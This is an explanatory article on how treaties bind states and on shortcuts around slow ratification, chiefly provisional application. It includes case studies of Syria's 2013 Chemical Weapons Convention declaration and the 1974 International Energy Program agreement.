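# Provisional Application and Other Ratification Shortcuts in International Agreements Made in a Crisis

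## How a treaty comes to bind a state and what causes the delay

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds only the states that consent to it. For most treaties, a state consents in two steps. A representative signs the text, and later, usually after parliament has approved it, the government ratifies the treaty by confirming to the other parties that the state accepts it. Ratification often comes years after signature, which may be too late in an emergency, so diplomats have developed several ways to make an agreement take effect sooner. The best known is provisional application, which means applying all or part of a treaty before it has entered into force for the state concerned.

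The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules on making and ending treaties. Governments can consult the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) for daily practice.

### From an agreed text to a binding treaty

Negotiators first adopt the treaty's text, by consensus or by vote. If a conference has not agreed on a voting rule, Article 9 of the Vienna Convention requires a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. Adoption fixes the text but does not bind any state to its substance. Under Article 24(4), only the procedural clauses (how to sign, how to join, when the treaty enters into force) apply from adoption, because states need them to take the next step.

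The original then goes to a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty and records signatures, consents and declarations. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties.

Signature comes next. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign on their own authority. Anyone else, such as an ambassador, needs "full powers", a document in which one of those three authorises a particular person to sign. The depositary checks this document before the signing. Most multilateral treaties use a simple signature, which signals that the state intends to work towards consent but creates no positive duty under the treaty.

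Each state then follows its domestic procedure for approving the treaty, and its constitution determines who acts. In the United States, the president sends the treaty to the Senate, where two thirds of the senators present must support it. In the United Kingdom, the government lays it before both Houses of Parliament, which can object.

Ratification is an act towards other states, separate from this domestic approval. People confuse the two partly because they use the same word for both. The US Senate, for example, does not ratify treaties; its vote empowers the president to ratify them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. To ratify a treaty, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a short instrument declaring that the state accepts it, and someone delivers the instrument to the depositary. When the depositary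 is the UN Secretary-General, the instrument has no effect until it arrives, so a state has not joined the treaty if its parliament approves it unanimously but its foreign ministry forgets to send the instrument to New York.

The last step is entry into force, when the treaty becomes fully binding, either in general or for one state. A state can complete every step within its control, including consent, and the treaty may still not be in force because too few other states have done the same.

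### Ways of consenting, and what a signatory owes in the meantime

Under Article 11 of the Vienna Convention, states can express consent to be bound by signature, exchange of instruments, ratification, acceptance, approval, accession or any other means they agree on. Acceptance and approval follow a signature and work the same way as ratification. Accession lets a state that never signed join in one step. When states need a treaty to bind them quickly, the most important choice is between signature and ratification.

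Under Article 12, a signature alone binds the state when the treaty gives signature that effect, when the negotiating states otherwise agreed that it should, or when the representative's full powers or the negotiation show that the state intended it to. Lawyers call this a definitive signature. Similarly, under Article 14, a state consents by ratification when the treaty calls for it, when the negotiating states otherwise agreed to require it, when the state's representative signed subject to ratification, or when the full powers or the negotiation show that the state intended to sign on that condition. Neither article makes one method the default, so the treaty's drafters choose between them.

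In practice, states nearly always choose ratification. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for drafters, describes definitive signature as common in bilateral treaties and rare in modern multilateral ones. If a treaty allows definitive signature but a signatory doesn't confirm in writing what its signature means, the Secretary-General assumes it is a simple signature. The Tampere Convention of 1998, on supplying telecommunications equipment after disasters, is one exception. A state could join it by signature alone or by signing and ratifying later, whichever suited its constitution.

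A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must, under Article 18, refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". This is a limited duty. Suppose a state signs a treaty that requires every party to keep a reserve of oil. It need not store any oil until it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force. It might breach Article 18 if it demolished the storage tanks on which the scheme depends, though even that is open to argument.

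A state can also end the duty easily, by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States and Israel both did this with the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, by notifying the UN Secretary-General. Article 18 also covers a state that has ratified and is waiting for others to do so, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". When ministers sign a treaty a month after a disaster, their states may therefore take on no legal obligation beyond the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

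### How an entry threshold works

The entry threshold is the number or weight of consents a treaty needs before it enters into force. Article 24 lets the negotiators set it. If they set none, every negotiating state must consent, a condition so demanding that the rule has never governed a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General. A state that consents after the treaty is in force is bound from the date of its consent, unless the treaty sets another date.

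The number of states that must consent before a treaty enters into force varies widely. The supplementary slavery convention of 1956 needed two, the tobacco control convention of 2003 forty and the Rome Statute sixty. Some treaties also depend on which states consent. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required 55 parties, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Most treaties then enter into force between thirty days and twelve months after the last necessary consent, so that the depositary has time to notify everyone and governments have time to adjust their laws.

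A high threshold for entry into force protects early joiners from carrying burdens that their rivals escape, and it keeps a treaty from starting without the states that matter most to it. It can also delay a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it. The CTBTO's *Signature and Ratification Guide* (2024), published 28 years after the treaty opened for signature, still explains to governments how to join.

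### Where the time goes

According to the United Nations handbook, a state that has signed a treaty generally faces no time limit for ratifying it.

Parliamentary timetables cause some of the delay. In the US, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act on a treaty, which then stays with the committee from one Congress to the next. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it when the Congress ends, the treaty returns to the committee, which must report it again. The British procedure is less demanding. The government must wait 21 sitting days before ratifying, according to the *Treaty* entry in the UK Parliament's guide to procedure. If the House of Commons votes against the treaty, the government can lay a statement of its reasons for ratifying anyway, which starts another 21 sitting days. Each period lasts several weeks, or much longer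 if the summer recess interrupts it.

*An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior* tracks 352 multilateral treaties that the US signed after 1945 and that were still awaiting approval at some point after 1967. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, after waits that averaged about 1.8 years and reached 43. The US eventually ratified 268, taking two years on average and 41 at most. The sample leaves out treaties that were approved quickly before 1967, which pushes the averages up, but the ratification average also leaves out the 84 treaties the US had not ratified, which pushes it down. Even so, much of the delay comes before the president sends a treaty to the Senate.

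Opposition often explains why a treaty stalls, but some treaties stall despite plenty of support. President Clinton sent the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to the Senate in 1994. It stayed on the priority lists of the next two presidents, and more than two thirds of senators were reported to favour it, but it still got no floor vote. *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior* attributes such delays to scarce Senate time and to voters rarely rewarding anyone for a treaty. A few determined opponents can stall a treaty even without the votes to defeat it, because when they threaten a long debate, the leadership moves on to something else.

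The statistics fit this account. Presidents whose party held more seats in Congress took longer to submit treaties to it, even though they should have found approval easier to get. An increase of one standard deviation in their party's share of seats was associated with a predicted delay about a year longer, presumably because they were using a friendly Congress to pass domestic laws. This correlation could have other explanations.

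If treaties wait mainly because other business takes priority, however, an urgent one can move ahead of the rest. The US signed the protocols admitting new members to NATO in March 2003, and the Senate consented in May. The long averages therefore probably overstate the delay an emergency agreement would face in its first weeks, while the crisis is still prominent in the news. They are a better guide to the delay once attention has faded.

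The need to pass implementing laws also causes delay. A briefing paper from CITP, a British trade policy research centre, describes the United Kingdom's "dualist" approach, under which nobody can invoke a treaty directly in national law and Parliament must legislate to give it effect. A careful government passes that legislation before it ratifies. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its national law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty that is in force for it, so a government that ratifies first and legislates later risks being in breach from the day the treaty takes effect. In the American data, treaties that required new legislation also waited longer in the Senate, although the estimate is of borderline statistical significance.

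Even bilateral treaties, which need only two ratifications, can stall at the domestic stage. Haftel and Thompson (2013), in *Delayed ratification*, found that some investment treaties are ratified soon after signature while others remain unratified for long periods.

With a multilateral treaty, a state must also wait for other states to consent. The Vienna Convention opened for signature on 23 May 1969 and needed 35 consents to enter into force. The official British print, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), lists dates that vary widely. Nigeria signed on the first day and ratified ten weeks later. The United Kingdom took fourteen months from signature to ratification. Honduras, which also signed on the first day, took more than ten years. Togo supplied the thirty-fifth consent on 28 December 1979, and the convention entered into force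 thirty days later, on 27 January 1980. By then Nigeria had waited a decade, because its early ratification counted as only one of the 35.

### Four shortcuts

Since the delay has several causes, the remedies differ in which step they remove.

1. Provisional application postpones ratification. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, while domestic approval and the entry threshold are both still outstanding. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) insists that this is no substitute for entry into force.
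2. Definitive signature skips ratification as a separate act. Any domestic approval that the constitution requires has to come before the signature, and the treaty must still reach its threshold.
3. A low entry threshold shortens the wait for other states. It does nothing to speed up any one parliament, and at first the treaty binds only the few states that have consented.
4. A binding decision of an existing organisation skips the new treaty altogether, along with its signature and ratification. The members gave their consent in advance, when they joined. Under the UN Charter, for example, they agreed to carry out the decisions of the Security Council. The limit is that the organisation can decide only what its founding treaty already empowers it to decide.

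Drafters can combine these devices and often need to. A definitive signature does little to speed up a treaty that must still wait for 44 named states, and a threshold of three is not much help if no parliament has yet put the treaty on its agenda.

States used these devices in two crises. Arab oil producers cut their output and began an embargo in October 1973. On 18 November 1974, a group of oil-importing countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program, a plan to share supplies in a shortage, and applied it provisionally from that day. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them, opened for signature on 26 September 1986. The Notification Convention entered into force on 27 October, 31 days later, and the Assistance Convention on 26 February 1987.

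## What provisional application commits a state to

The Vienna Convention deals with provisional application in one short article. Under Article 25(1), states apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states "have in some other manner so agreed". Under Article 25(2), a state can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, unless they have agreed otherwise.

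The article does not define provisional application, fix a starting date, set a time limit or specify what a state owes the others in the meantime. *Provisional Application of Treaties* (Mik, 2022) describes two earlier drafts that did limit the duration. A 1956 draft would have ended the obligation if full entry into force was unreasonably delayed, and a 1962 draft would have let a state leave after such a delay on six months' notice. Neither limit was kept, and some provisional arrangements, such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, have lasted for decades.

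States regularly use provisional application, but only for a small share of their treaties. Gómez-Robledo (2018), in *The Provisional Application of Treaties*, put the number of provisionally applied treaties registered with the United Nations at 1,733. Mik cites an estimate that states provisionally apply about 3 per cent of the treaties registered each year. Most provisionally applied treaties are bilateral.

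The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that works to codify international law, took up the subject in 2012 to fill the gaps in Article 25. Gómez-Robledo led the study as special rapporteur, and the Commission adopted the Guide in 2021. The Guide's twelve guidelines are not binding, but the Commission considers most of the Guide a statement of existing law and some of it recommendation. Guidelines 3 to 9 cover provisional application from the agreement that starts it to the notice that ends it.

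### How states agree to it and when it starts

Guideline 3 repeats the general rule of Article 25 but drops the reference to "negotiating" states, because states that took no part in the negotiations also apply treaties provisionally. Montenegro, for example, became independent in 2006, after Protocol No. 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights had been negotiated, but it could still choose to apply parts of the protocol provisionally. The guideline also makes clear that provisional application works state by state, so a treaty can be in force among forty states that have ratified it while five others still apply it provisionally.

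States can limit provisional application to a treaty's most important provisions. Under the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, a state may declare that it will provisionally apply Articles 6 and 7, which prohibit some arms transfers and require exporters to assess the risks of others. Gómez-Robledo (2014), in *Second report on the provisional application of treaties*, counted 18 states that had made this declaration. Sixteen of them had already ratified the treaty, so they were mainly waiting for other states to ratify it.

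Which delay a state can avoid depends on when it may make such a declaration. The Arms Trade Treaty allows it at signature, before any parliament has voted. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 allows it only when a state ratifies or otherwise consents to be bound. By then the domestic procedure is normally over, so the state can avoid only the wait for entry into force.

Guideline 4 lists the forms that the agreement can take. The treaty itself may oblige every signatory to apply it provisionally or let each state opt in or out. If the treaty has no such clause, states can conclude a separate treaty. Members of the Caribbean Community did this in 2002 so that their new climate change centre could start work before seven states had ratified its founding agreement. A separate treaty can be as simple as an exchange of diplomatic notes, which the United States and Ukraine used to start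 applying their treaty on mutual legal assistance.

States can also agree through a resolution of an international organisation or conference. The General Assembly of the World Tourism Organization once decided to apply an amendment to the organisation's statutes provisionally because too few members had approved it. But a majority can often adopt a resolution over the objections of a minority. The Commission's 2018 draft simply listed resolutions as one possible form. In comments that Mik quotes, the United States objected that a resolution cannot create obligations for states that did not consent to it. Under the 2021 text, the resolution must reflect "the agreement of the States or international organizations concerned".

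The last form on the list is a declaration by one state that the others accept. The International Law Commission's commentary sets a stricter test for this form. The other states must accept the declaration expressly, preferably in writing, and it is not enough that they fail to object.

Under Guideline 5, provisional application starts when the states have agreed it should. Russia and Serbia applied a gas supply agreement from the day they signed it, while Russia and Azerbaijan agreed to wait 30 days after signing a road bridge agreement. The European Union and the United Kingdom signed their Trade and Cooperation Agreement on 30 December 2020 and applied it from 1 January 2021. Provisional application of the EU's free trade agreement with South Korea could start only after each side had notified the other that it had completed its domestic procedures.

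### Whether a provisionally applied treaty is binding

Lawyers have long disagreed about what a state owes when it applies a treaty that is not yet in force. Some think the treaty binds the state as if it were in force, while others think the state only follows the treaty in practice and breaks no legal obligation if it stops.

The disagreement goes back to the drafting of Article 25. The Commission's 1966 draft referred to treaties that "enter into force provisionally", which suggests that such treaties bind in the ordinary way, but for a limited time. At the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia proposed the words "applied provisionally" instead. Mik explains that their proposal treated provisional application as a factual situation rather than a legal one. The conference accepted the new wording.

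The drafting history still gives the factual view only weak support, because delegates did not agree that the new words removed the obligation. The British delegation understood the words to mean that a state which had agreed to provisional application must keep its agreement. Yugoslavia, one of the two sponsors, proposed adding that states must perform a provisionally applied treaty in good faith. The drafting committee left this out because it thought the point was obvious.

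It is hard to see how a clause in a treaty that is not in force can oblige anyone to apply that treaty. Mik concludes that the obligation must come from a second agreement, which exists in law even if the states never wrote it down separately. By signing a treaty that contains the clause, they also agree to apply the treaty before it enters into force. Gómez-Robledo considered this theory and found that provisional application has legal effects whether or not the theory is correct.

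Under Guideline 6, provisional application "produces a legally binding obligation to apply the treaty" unless the states agree otherwise, and states must perform that obligation in good faith. The Commission's main reason is that the obligation comes from the states' own agreement. Such agreements often don't specify their legal effect, so a default rule is needed, and the Commission found that state practice supported a binding one.

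Governments had largely accepted this before the Commission finished, and the factual view now has little support. Thirty-two delegations spoke on the subject in the UN General Assembly's legal committee in 2015. According to Gómez-Robledo's *Fourth report on the provisional application of treaties* (2016), they generally agreed that provisional application has legal effects, and appeared to agree that a state is internationally responsible if it breaches a provisionally applied treaty.

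Provisional application commits a state to much more in practice than signature alone. In the earlier example of a treaty on oil reserves, a state that has agreed to apply the treaty provisionally must store oil from the agreed date, even if its parliament has never debated the treaty, while a state that has only signed need not store any.

The 2018 draft of Guideline 6 would have obliged states to apply the treaty "as if the treaty were in force", but the International Law Commission left those words out of the final text. In its commentary, the Commission explained that provisional application is not meant to create "the whole range of rights and obligations" that follow from consent to be bound, and that some rules of treaty law do not apply to it.

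Mik complains that the Commission did not specify which rules it meant. That is a fair criticism of the commentary on Guideline 6, though the commentary on Guideline 9 partly answers it by excluding the usual procedures for ending a treaty. The United States had told the Commission that an important difference between provisional application and entry into force is that a state can generally end provisional application more easily. This is probably the most useful way to understand the distinction. While provisional application lasts, the state must still do what the treaty requires.

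Three limits apply even while it lasts.

- States can agree that provisional application will not be legally binding. The United Kingdom, for example, does not regard it as binding in itself under a memorandum of understanding, a type of document that the British government generally does not treat as a treaty.
- The obligation exists only among the states concerned, which means those applying the treaty provisionally and any for which it is already in force. Mik infers that a signatory that does neither cannot complain when another state fails to perform.
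- Provisional application does not change the treaty's content. A state that wants to apply a weaker version needs the others to agree to it.

### Reservations and breach

A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes the legal effect of particular treaty provisions for itself. States often make reservations when they sign or ratify a treaty. The law is unsettled on whether they can also do so when they agree to provisional application, and Guideline 7 leaves the question open.

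Under the 2018 draft, a state could make a reservation when it agreed to provisional application, following the ordinary rules. The United States asked the Commission to delete the guideline because no practice supported it. Gómez-Robledo had looked for examples and found none, although he saw no objection in principle to such reservations. He suggested that states avoid provisional application clauses covering provisions to which they would need to make reservations. That seems plausible, since states can often apply only part of a treaty or opt out altogether. The Commission kept the guideline but reduced it to a statement that the Guide does not decide the matter.

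Because provisional application is binding, a state that breaches a provisionally applied treaty commits an internationally wrongful act under Guideline 8 and is responsible to the other states concerned. Under Guideline 10, it cannot use its national law as an excuse. If the breach is serious, another state can suspend provisional application towards the offender alone and resume it once the offender has remedied the breach.

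### How a state leaves and what it still owes

Provisional application most often ends when the treaty enters into force between the states concerned (Guideline 9). The treaty then binds them in full. If it enters into force for only some of them, the rest can continue to apply it provisionally.

The other usual way to end provisional application is by notice under Article 25(2). Belgium, Poland and Hungary proposed this exit at the Vienna Conference. By default, a state needs only to notify the others that it does not intend to become a party, without giving a reason or getting their consent. The International Law Commission considered requiring a notice period but decided against it, partly to keep provisional application flexible and partly because there was too little practice to support a rule. The exit can therefore take effect as soon as the others receive the notice.

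Leaving a treaty that is in force is much harder. A state must normally follow the treaty's withdrawal clause or obtain the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no such clause, under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention a state cannot withdraw without that consent unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

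An easy exit makes it less risky for a government to accept obligations before parliament has voted, but it also means that other states cannot rely on those obligations for long. Immediate departure could do real damage if a new body needs staff and money, or if one state has to spend heavily because another has promised to do the same. The Commission recognised part of this problem in its commentary, which advised sufficient advance notice for treaties that set up institutions.

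Read literally, Article 25(2) lets a state stop provisional application only by announcing that it will not join the treaty at all. But a government might want to suspend its obligations while parliament is still debating. Guideline 9(3) lets it do so on other grounds, even if it still intends to become a party, provided that it notifies the other states. Gómez-Robledo adds that nothing in the Vienna Convention prevents a state from ending provisional application and ratifying the treaty later.

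A state that ends provisional application no longer has to apply the treaty, but under Guideline 9(4), the rights, obligations and legal situations already created through provisional application survive unless the states agree otherwise. The Commission modelled this rule on Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, which covers treaties that have ended. For example, a state that received emergency oil from its partners on credit must still pay for it after leaving.

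Drafters can replace nearly all of these defaults. Under the EU's agreement with South Korea, a notice ending provisional application takes effect on the first day of the following month. The 2009 agreement on applying parts of Protocol No. 14 provisionally lists only two ways for that application to end, the protocol's entry into force and a further agreement among the parties. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects foreign investment in energy, departs furthest from the defaults. Under its Article 45, which Gómez-Robledo reproduces, exit takes effect 60 days after notice. For most signatories, the treaty then protects investments made during provisional application for another twenty years, even if the state never ratified it.

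### Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention

In September 2013, Syria declared that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, although the treaty has no provisional application clause. The Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy their stocks. It was already in force for 189 other parties, but it would bind Syria only on the thirtieth day after Syria deposited its instrument of accession.

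On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack struck Ghouta, a suburban area of Damascus. On 12 September, amid high international tension, Syria told the UN Secretary-General, the depositary of the Chemical Weapons Convention, that it intended to apply the convention provisionally. The OPCW (2013), which carries out the convention, treated this as a "request" and announced the next day that it had forwarded it to the parties to consider.

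Syria deposited its instrument of accession on 14 September without waiting for an answer, and declared that it would apply the convention provisionally until the convention entered into force for it on 14 October. The Secretary-General circulated the declaration to all the parties the same day, and none objected.

The OPCW's Executive Council then relied on the declaration in its decision of 27 September, which states that provisional application "gives immediate effect" to the convention's provisions for Syria. Ban (2013) passed the decision to the Security Council in *Letter dated 27 September 2013 from the Secretary-General*. The Executive Council gave Syria seven days to supply further details of its weapons and told the OPCW's staff to begin inspections by 1 October, two weeks before the convention was due to enter into force for Syria. It required Syria to destroy its production equipment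 by 1 November and to eliminate all its chemical weapons material in the first half of 2014. It also declared that the decision created no precedent, because the situation was extraordinary.

The International Law Commission cites the case in a footnote to its commentary on Guideline 4 as an example of provisional application by declaration, but the case fits the Commission's rules poorly. The main text of the commentary requires express acceptance by the other states, "as opposed to mere non-objection", while the footnote records only that neither the parties nor the OPCW objected. Gómez-Robledo wrote more openly in 2018 that the parties' silence had been taken as agreement.

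One way to reconcile the two is to treat the Executive Council's decision as the express acceptance, although only some of the parties sit on the Council. Because the decision came 13 days after Syria's declaration, provisional application would then have lasted 17 days rather than a month. The Commission did not say whether it read the case this way. Nobody had much reason to raise the question in 2013, since Syria and the other parties all professed to want the same result. It would have mattered a great deal if Syria had later denied having any obligations before 14 October.

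The case is also weaker evidence that provisional application can avoid slow ratification than it first appears. Syria's government had already completed domestic approval by decree and consented to the convention in full, so provisional application removed only the 30-day wait that followed. Syria was also under exceptional pressure, and the other parties wanted it to start at once.

### Voluntary use and domestic procedures

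Some governments and members of the International Law Commission worried early on that a study of provisional application would promote a way around national constitutions. The Commission responded in the Guide's general commentary that it was not creating any presumption in favour of provisional application, and that the practice is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures".

The General Assembly was similarly careful in Resolution 76/113, *Provisional application of treaties* (9 December 2021). It welcomed the completion of the Commission's work and annexed the guidelines, but it only "took note" of the Guide and brought it to states' attention. It also stressed the "essentially voluntary and optional nature" of provisional application.

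Provisional application is voluntary in the sense that a state is free to refuse it at the start, but once the state has agreed, it must perform until it leaves. If a treaty makes provisional application automatic on signature and offers no opt-out, a state that objects can refuse only by not signing. Turkey told the Commission that treaties should offer provisional application only as an option that states select by declaration, but the Guide allows both designs.

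No separate guideline enforces the warning about domestic procedures. The Commission describes provisional application as giving a treaty effect before states have completed "all internal and international requirements" for entry into force, so a state's obligations may begin while some domestic steps are still outstanding. No guideline makes a parliamentary vote a general condition for starting provisional application, so any such condition has to come from the treaty's text or from national law.

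## The International Energy Program: applied by every signatory from the day it was signed

In response to the oil crisis of 1973–74, sixteen oil-importing countries set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) and gave it a plan for sharing oil in a shortage. The plan is in the Agreement on an International Energy Program (the IEP Agreement), which they signed in Paris on 18 November 1974. The treaty entered into force 427 days later, on 19 January 1976, and all sixteen applied it provisionally in the meantime. They also adopted the same plan through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to which they already belonged, so they used two shortcuts at once.

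### Why the founders wanted a binding treaty

Neither shortcut shortened the negotiations, which took most of a year. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, proposed an "Energy Action Group" of consumer countries in a speech on 12 December 1973. Thirteen countries met in Washington the following February, and all but France agreed to continue. Five more countries joined the talks in Brussels, which lasted until November and produced a plan for the next oil crisis.

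Richard Scott, who took part in the Brussels talks as a member of the secretariat, later wrote the IEA's official history (1994). He explains that the founders distrusted looser arrangements because two had just failed. European members had not fully followed a 1971 OECD recommendation to hold emergency oil stocks. A 1972 OECD decision had given them a scheme for sharing oil in an emergency, but when the emergency came they lacked the political will to start it.

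When a country with more oil ships some abroad during a shortage, its government accepts hardship at home in return for a promise that other countries would do the same for it. Scott argues that no government could reasonably be expected to do this unless it was confident that the others would keep their promises. Oil producers might also press individual members not to share. The founders hoped that a formal treaty would make the promises more convincing and help governments justify the sacrifice to their voters.

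This argument explains the failure of the stockpiling recommendation better than the failure of the 1972 scheme. That scheme never ran because nobody decided to start it, and a treaty that needed a similar decision could have failed the same way. The founders therefore also changed how an emergency plan starts.

### How the oil sharing was meant to work

Belgium, the depositary, registered the treaty with the United Nations, which published it in its Treaty Series as *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1977). The first chapters require each member to hold enough emergency reserves to last at least 60 days without net oil imports, to keep a programme ready for cutting consumption, and to take the measures it would need to share oil.

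Sharing begins when the group loses, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7 per cent of its consumption. Every member must then cut its consumption by 7 per cent. If the loss reaches 12 per cent, the required cut rises to 10 per cent. Reserves cover the rest of the gap, and the members divide the available oil by a formula.

Suppose the members together consume 100 units a day and their supplies fall to 90. A cut of 7 per cent brings consumption down to 93, so 3 units must come from reserves. A country that normally consumes 20 units may consume 18.6. If it has a fifth of the group's reserve commitments, it must draw 0.6 from its reserves, so its share of the available supply is 18. If its own production and imports come to 15, the other members owe it 3 units, and if they come to 19, it owes the others 1.

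A separate rule covers a shortage that hits one country. That country absorbs a loss of up to 7 per cent of its consumption, and the others make up anything beyond that.

Under the treaty, the emergency measures start almost automatically. Once the IEA's staff find that supplies have fallen far enough, a committee of senior officials has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report to the Governing Board, on which all members sit. The Board must meet within a further 48 hours. Members then have 15 days to carry out the measures, unless a special majority of the Board votes within two days to stop or change them. Opponents of sharing therefore have to find the votes to stop it, whereas the 1972 scheme required agreement before sharing could start.

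A procedure that runs in days would have been of little use if the treaty took years to become binding. According to Scott, the founders wanted the programme to operate at once but expected ratification to take six months or longer.

### Three instruments in four days

The first of the three instruments was the OECD's *Decision of the Council Establishing an International Energy Agency* (1974). The Council adopted it on 15 November, and it entered into force the same day. It needed no ratification because the members had accepted the Council's power to take such decisions when they joined the OECD.

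This decision created the IEA as an autonomous body within the OECD. It made the agency's staff part of the OECD secretariat and its budget part of the OECD budget. Under Article 4, the new Governing Board could make decisions binding on the participating countries. The decision listed six broad aims and left the Board to decide on a programme to achieve them. It did not contain the oil-sharing plan.

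The Council could act only unanimously, but members could abstain, and Finland, France and Greece did. The founders had worried most about France, which had stayed out of the Brussels talks, and Scott records that they had no clear assurance of success until shortly before the vote. A French veto would have forced them to rewrite the treaty, because its text assumed that the agency would be part of the OECD. They therefore waited for the Council's vote before signing.

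The second instrument was the IEP Agreement, signed three days later. It supplied the detailed duties and voting rules that the Council Decision lacked. Scott acknowledges that the founders could have made the whole programme binding through the Council Decision. They preferred a treaty partly because it would commit their parliaments and partly because it would stand on its own in international law. But the treaty contained no clause creating the agency, so it depended on the Council Decision for that.

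The Governing Board first met immediately after the signing and adopted the third instrument, a decision of about a page that is reprinted in an IEA collection of the agency's principal documents (1995). The Board adopted the treaty's programme as a programme of the agency, made the committees described in the treaty organs of the agency, and required the participating countries to fulfil the programme's obligations. It acted under its powers from the Council Decision, so it did not need the treaty to be in force.

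The sixteen countries thus accepted the same obligations twice on the same day, through a treaty that none of them had yet ratified and through an organisation that could already bind them. This makes it harder to say how much provisional application achieved. Scott credits it with launching the agency "immediately upon signature", but the agency was already three days old, and the Board's decision would have bound its members anyway.

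Provisional application still mattered for two reasons. Under Article 13(a) of the OECD decision, a country normally lost its membership of the agency if the treaty stopped applying to it, so the organisation's decisions alone could not keep most members in. The treaty also let governments begin before they had passed all the necessary laws. The Board's decision contains no such allowance, but it probably incorporated the treaty's, since it adopted the programme "in accordance with its terms" and the allowance would have been worthless if a parallel decision had cancelled it on the same day.

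### Deadlines, extensions and exits

Article 68(1) of the IEA's *Agreement On An International Energy Programme* requires all signatories to apply the treaty provisionally from 18 November 1974, "to the extent possible not inconsistent with their legislation". The article covers the whole treaty and offers no way to opt out. The Vienna Convention was not yet in force in 1974, so the founders relied on their own clause and on earlier examples, including the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

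According to Scott, the words about legislation let a member justify a failure to perform by pointing to its national law, as long as it was only applying the treaty provisionally. (Courts have since disagreed about how far similar words in the Energy Charter Treaty reach.) Once the treaty was in force for a member, it had to change any law that stood in the way, because Article 66 requires each country to take the necessary measures, "including any necessary legislative measures".

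Article 67 gave each signatory until 1 May 1975, less than six months, to complete its constitutional procedures and notify Belgium that it consented to be bound. A signatory that needed longer could ask the Governing Board, which could extend its deadline by majority vote.

Under Article 68(2), provisional application could end in three ways:

- the treaty entered into force for the state
- 60 days passed after Belgium received notice that the state would not consent to be bound
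- the state's deadline expired without its consent or an extension

The time limit is unusual, since provisional application often has none. Under the IEP Agreement, a state that did nothing would drop out. The 60-day notice period gave the other members some warning of a departure, which they would not get under the Vienna Convention's default rule.

A country that applied the treaty provisionally was otherwise a full member. Article 1 defines "Participating Countries" to include such states, so they voted, shared the costs and had to accept the Board's decisions. In May 1976, for example, the Board adopted an emergency management manual by majority vote, with Italy opposed. The decision bound Italy even though it did not ratify the treaty for almost two more years.

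Article 71 let other OECD members join the treaty provisionally too. New Zealand did so in March 1975, Greece in September 1976 and Portugal in May 1980. The original text allowed this only until 1 May 1975, but the Board removed the deadline a year after it passed. Norway, which had its own oil and did not want to be a full member, signed a separate agreement with the IEA in February 1975. Norway also applied that agreement provisionally, as far as its legislation allowed, but would share oil in an emergency only if its government chose to.

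### When the signatories consented

The table uses the dates in Scott's appendix. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on an International Energy Program* gives the same ones.

| Signatory | Consent to be bound | Days after signing | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 24 April 1975 | 157 | 19 January 1976 |
| Japan (see below) | 30 April 1975 | 163 | 19 January 1976 |
| Denmark | 19 June 1975 | 213 | 19 January 1976 |
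| Ireland | 28 July 1975 | 252 | 19 January 1976 |
| West Germany | 20 October 1975 | 336 | 19 January 1976 |
| United Kingdom | 30 October 1975 | 346 | 19 January 1976 |
| Spain | 17 November 1975 | 364 | 19 January 1976 |
| Switzerland | 8 December 1975 | 385 | 19 January 1976 |
| Canada | 17 December 1975 | 394 | 19 January 1976 |
| Sweden | 18 December 1975 | 395 | 19 January 1976 |
| United States | 9 January 1976 | 417 | 19 January 1976 |
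| Netherlands | 30 March 1976 | 498 | 9 April 1976 |
| Austria | 30 June 1976 | 590 | 10 July 1976 |
| Belgium | 29 July 1976 | 619 | 8 August 1976 |
| Italy | 3 February 1978 | 1,173 | 13 February 1978 |
| Turkey | 24 April 1981 | 2,349 | 4 May 1981 |

Only Luxembourg and Japan met the deadline of 1 May 1975. Nine of the sixteen signatories took more than a year, even though none of them opposed the treaty and they had all just been through the crisis it addressed. Belgium, which had chaired the negotiations and was the treaty's depositary, took more than twenty months.

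### How Japan stayed in without ratifying

Both lists of dates give 30 April 1975 as the day Japan consented to be bound by the treaty. But Scott writes in his main text that Japan never ratified the treaty, because it considered itself sufficiently bound by the decisions of the OECD Council and the Governing Board. Elsewhere he contradicts this by counting Japan among the eleven states whose consents brought the treaty into force.

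The route he describes is in Article 13(b) of the OECD decision. A country that had signed the treaty could remain in the IEA after the treaty stopped applying to it. To stay, it had to notify the Governing Board and the Belgian government in writing that it regarded the Board's adoption of the programme as binding. It would then have the same rights and obligations as a country for which the treaty was fully in force, unless the Board decided otherwise.

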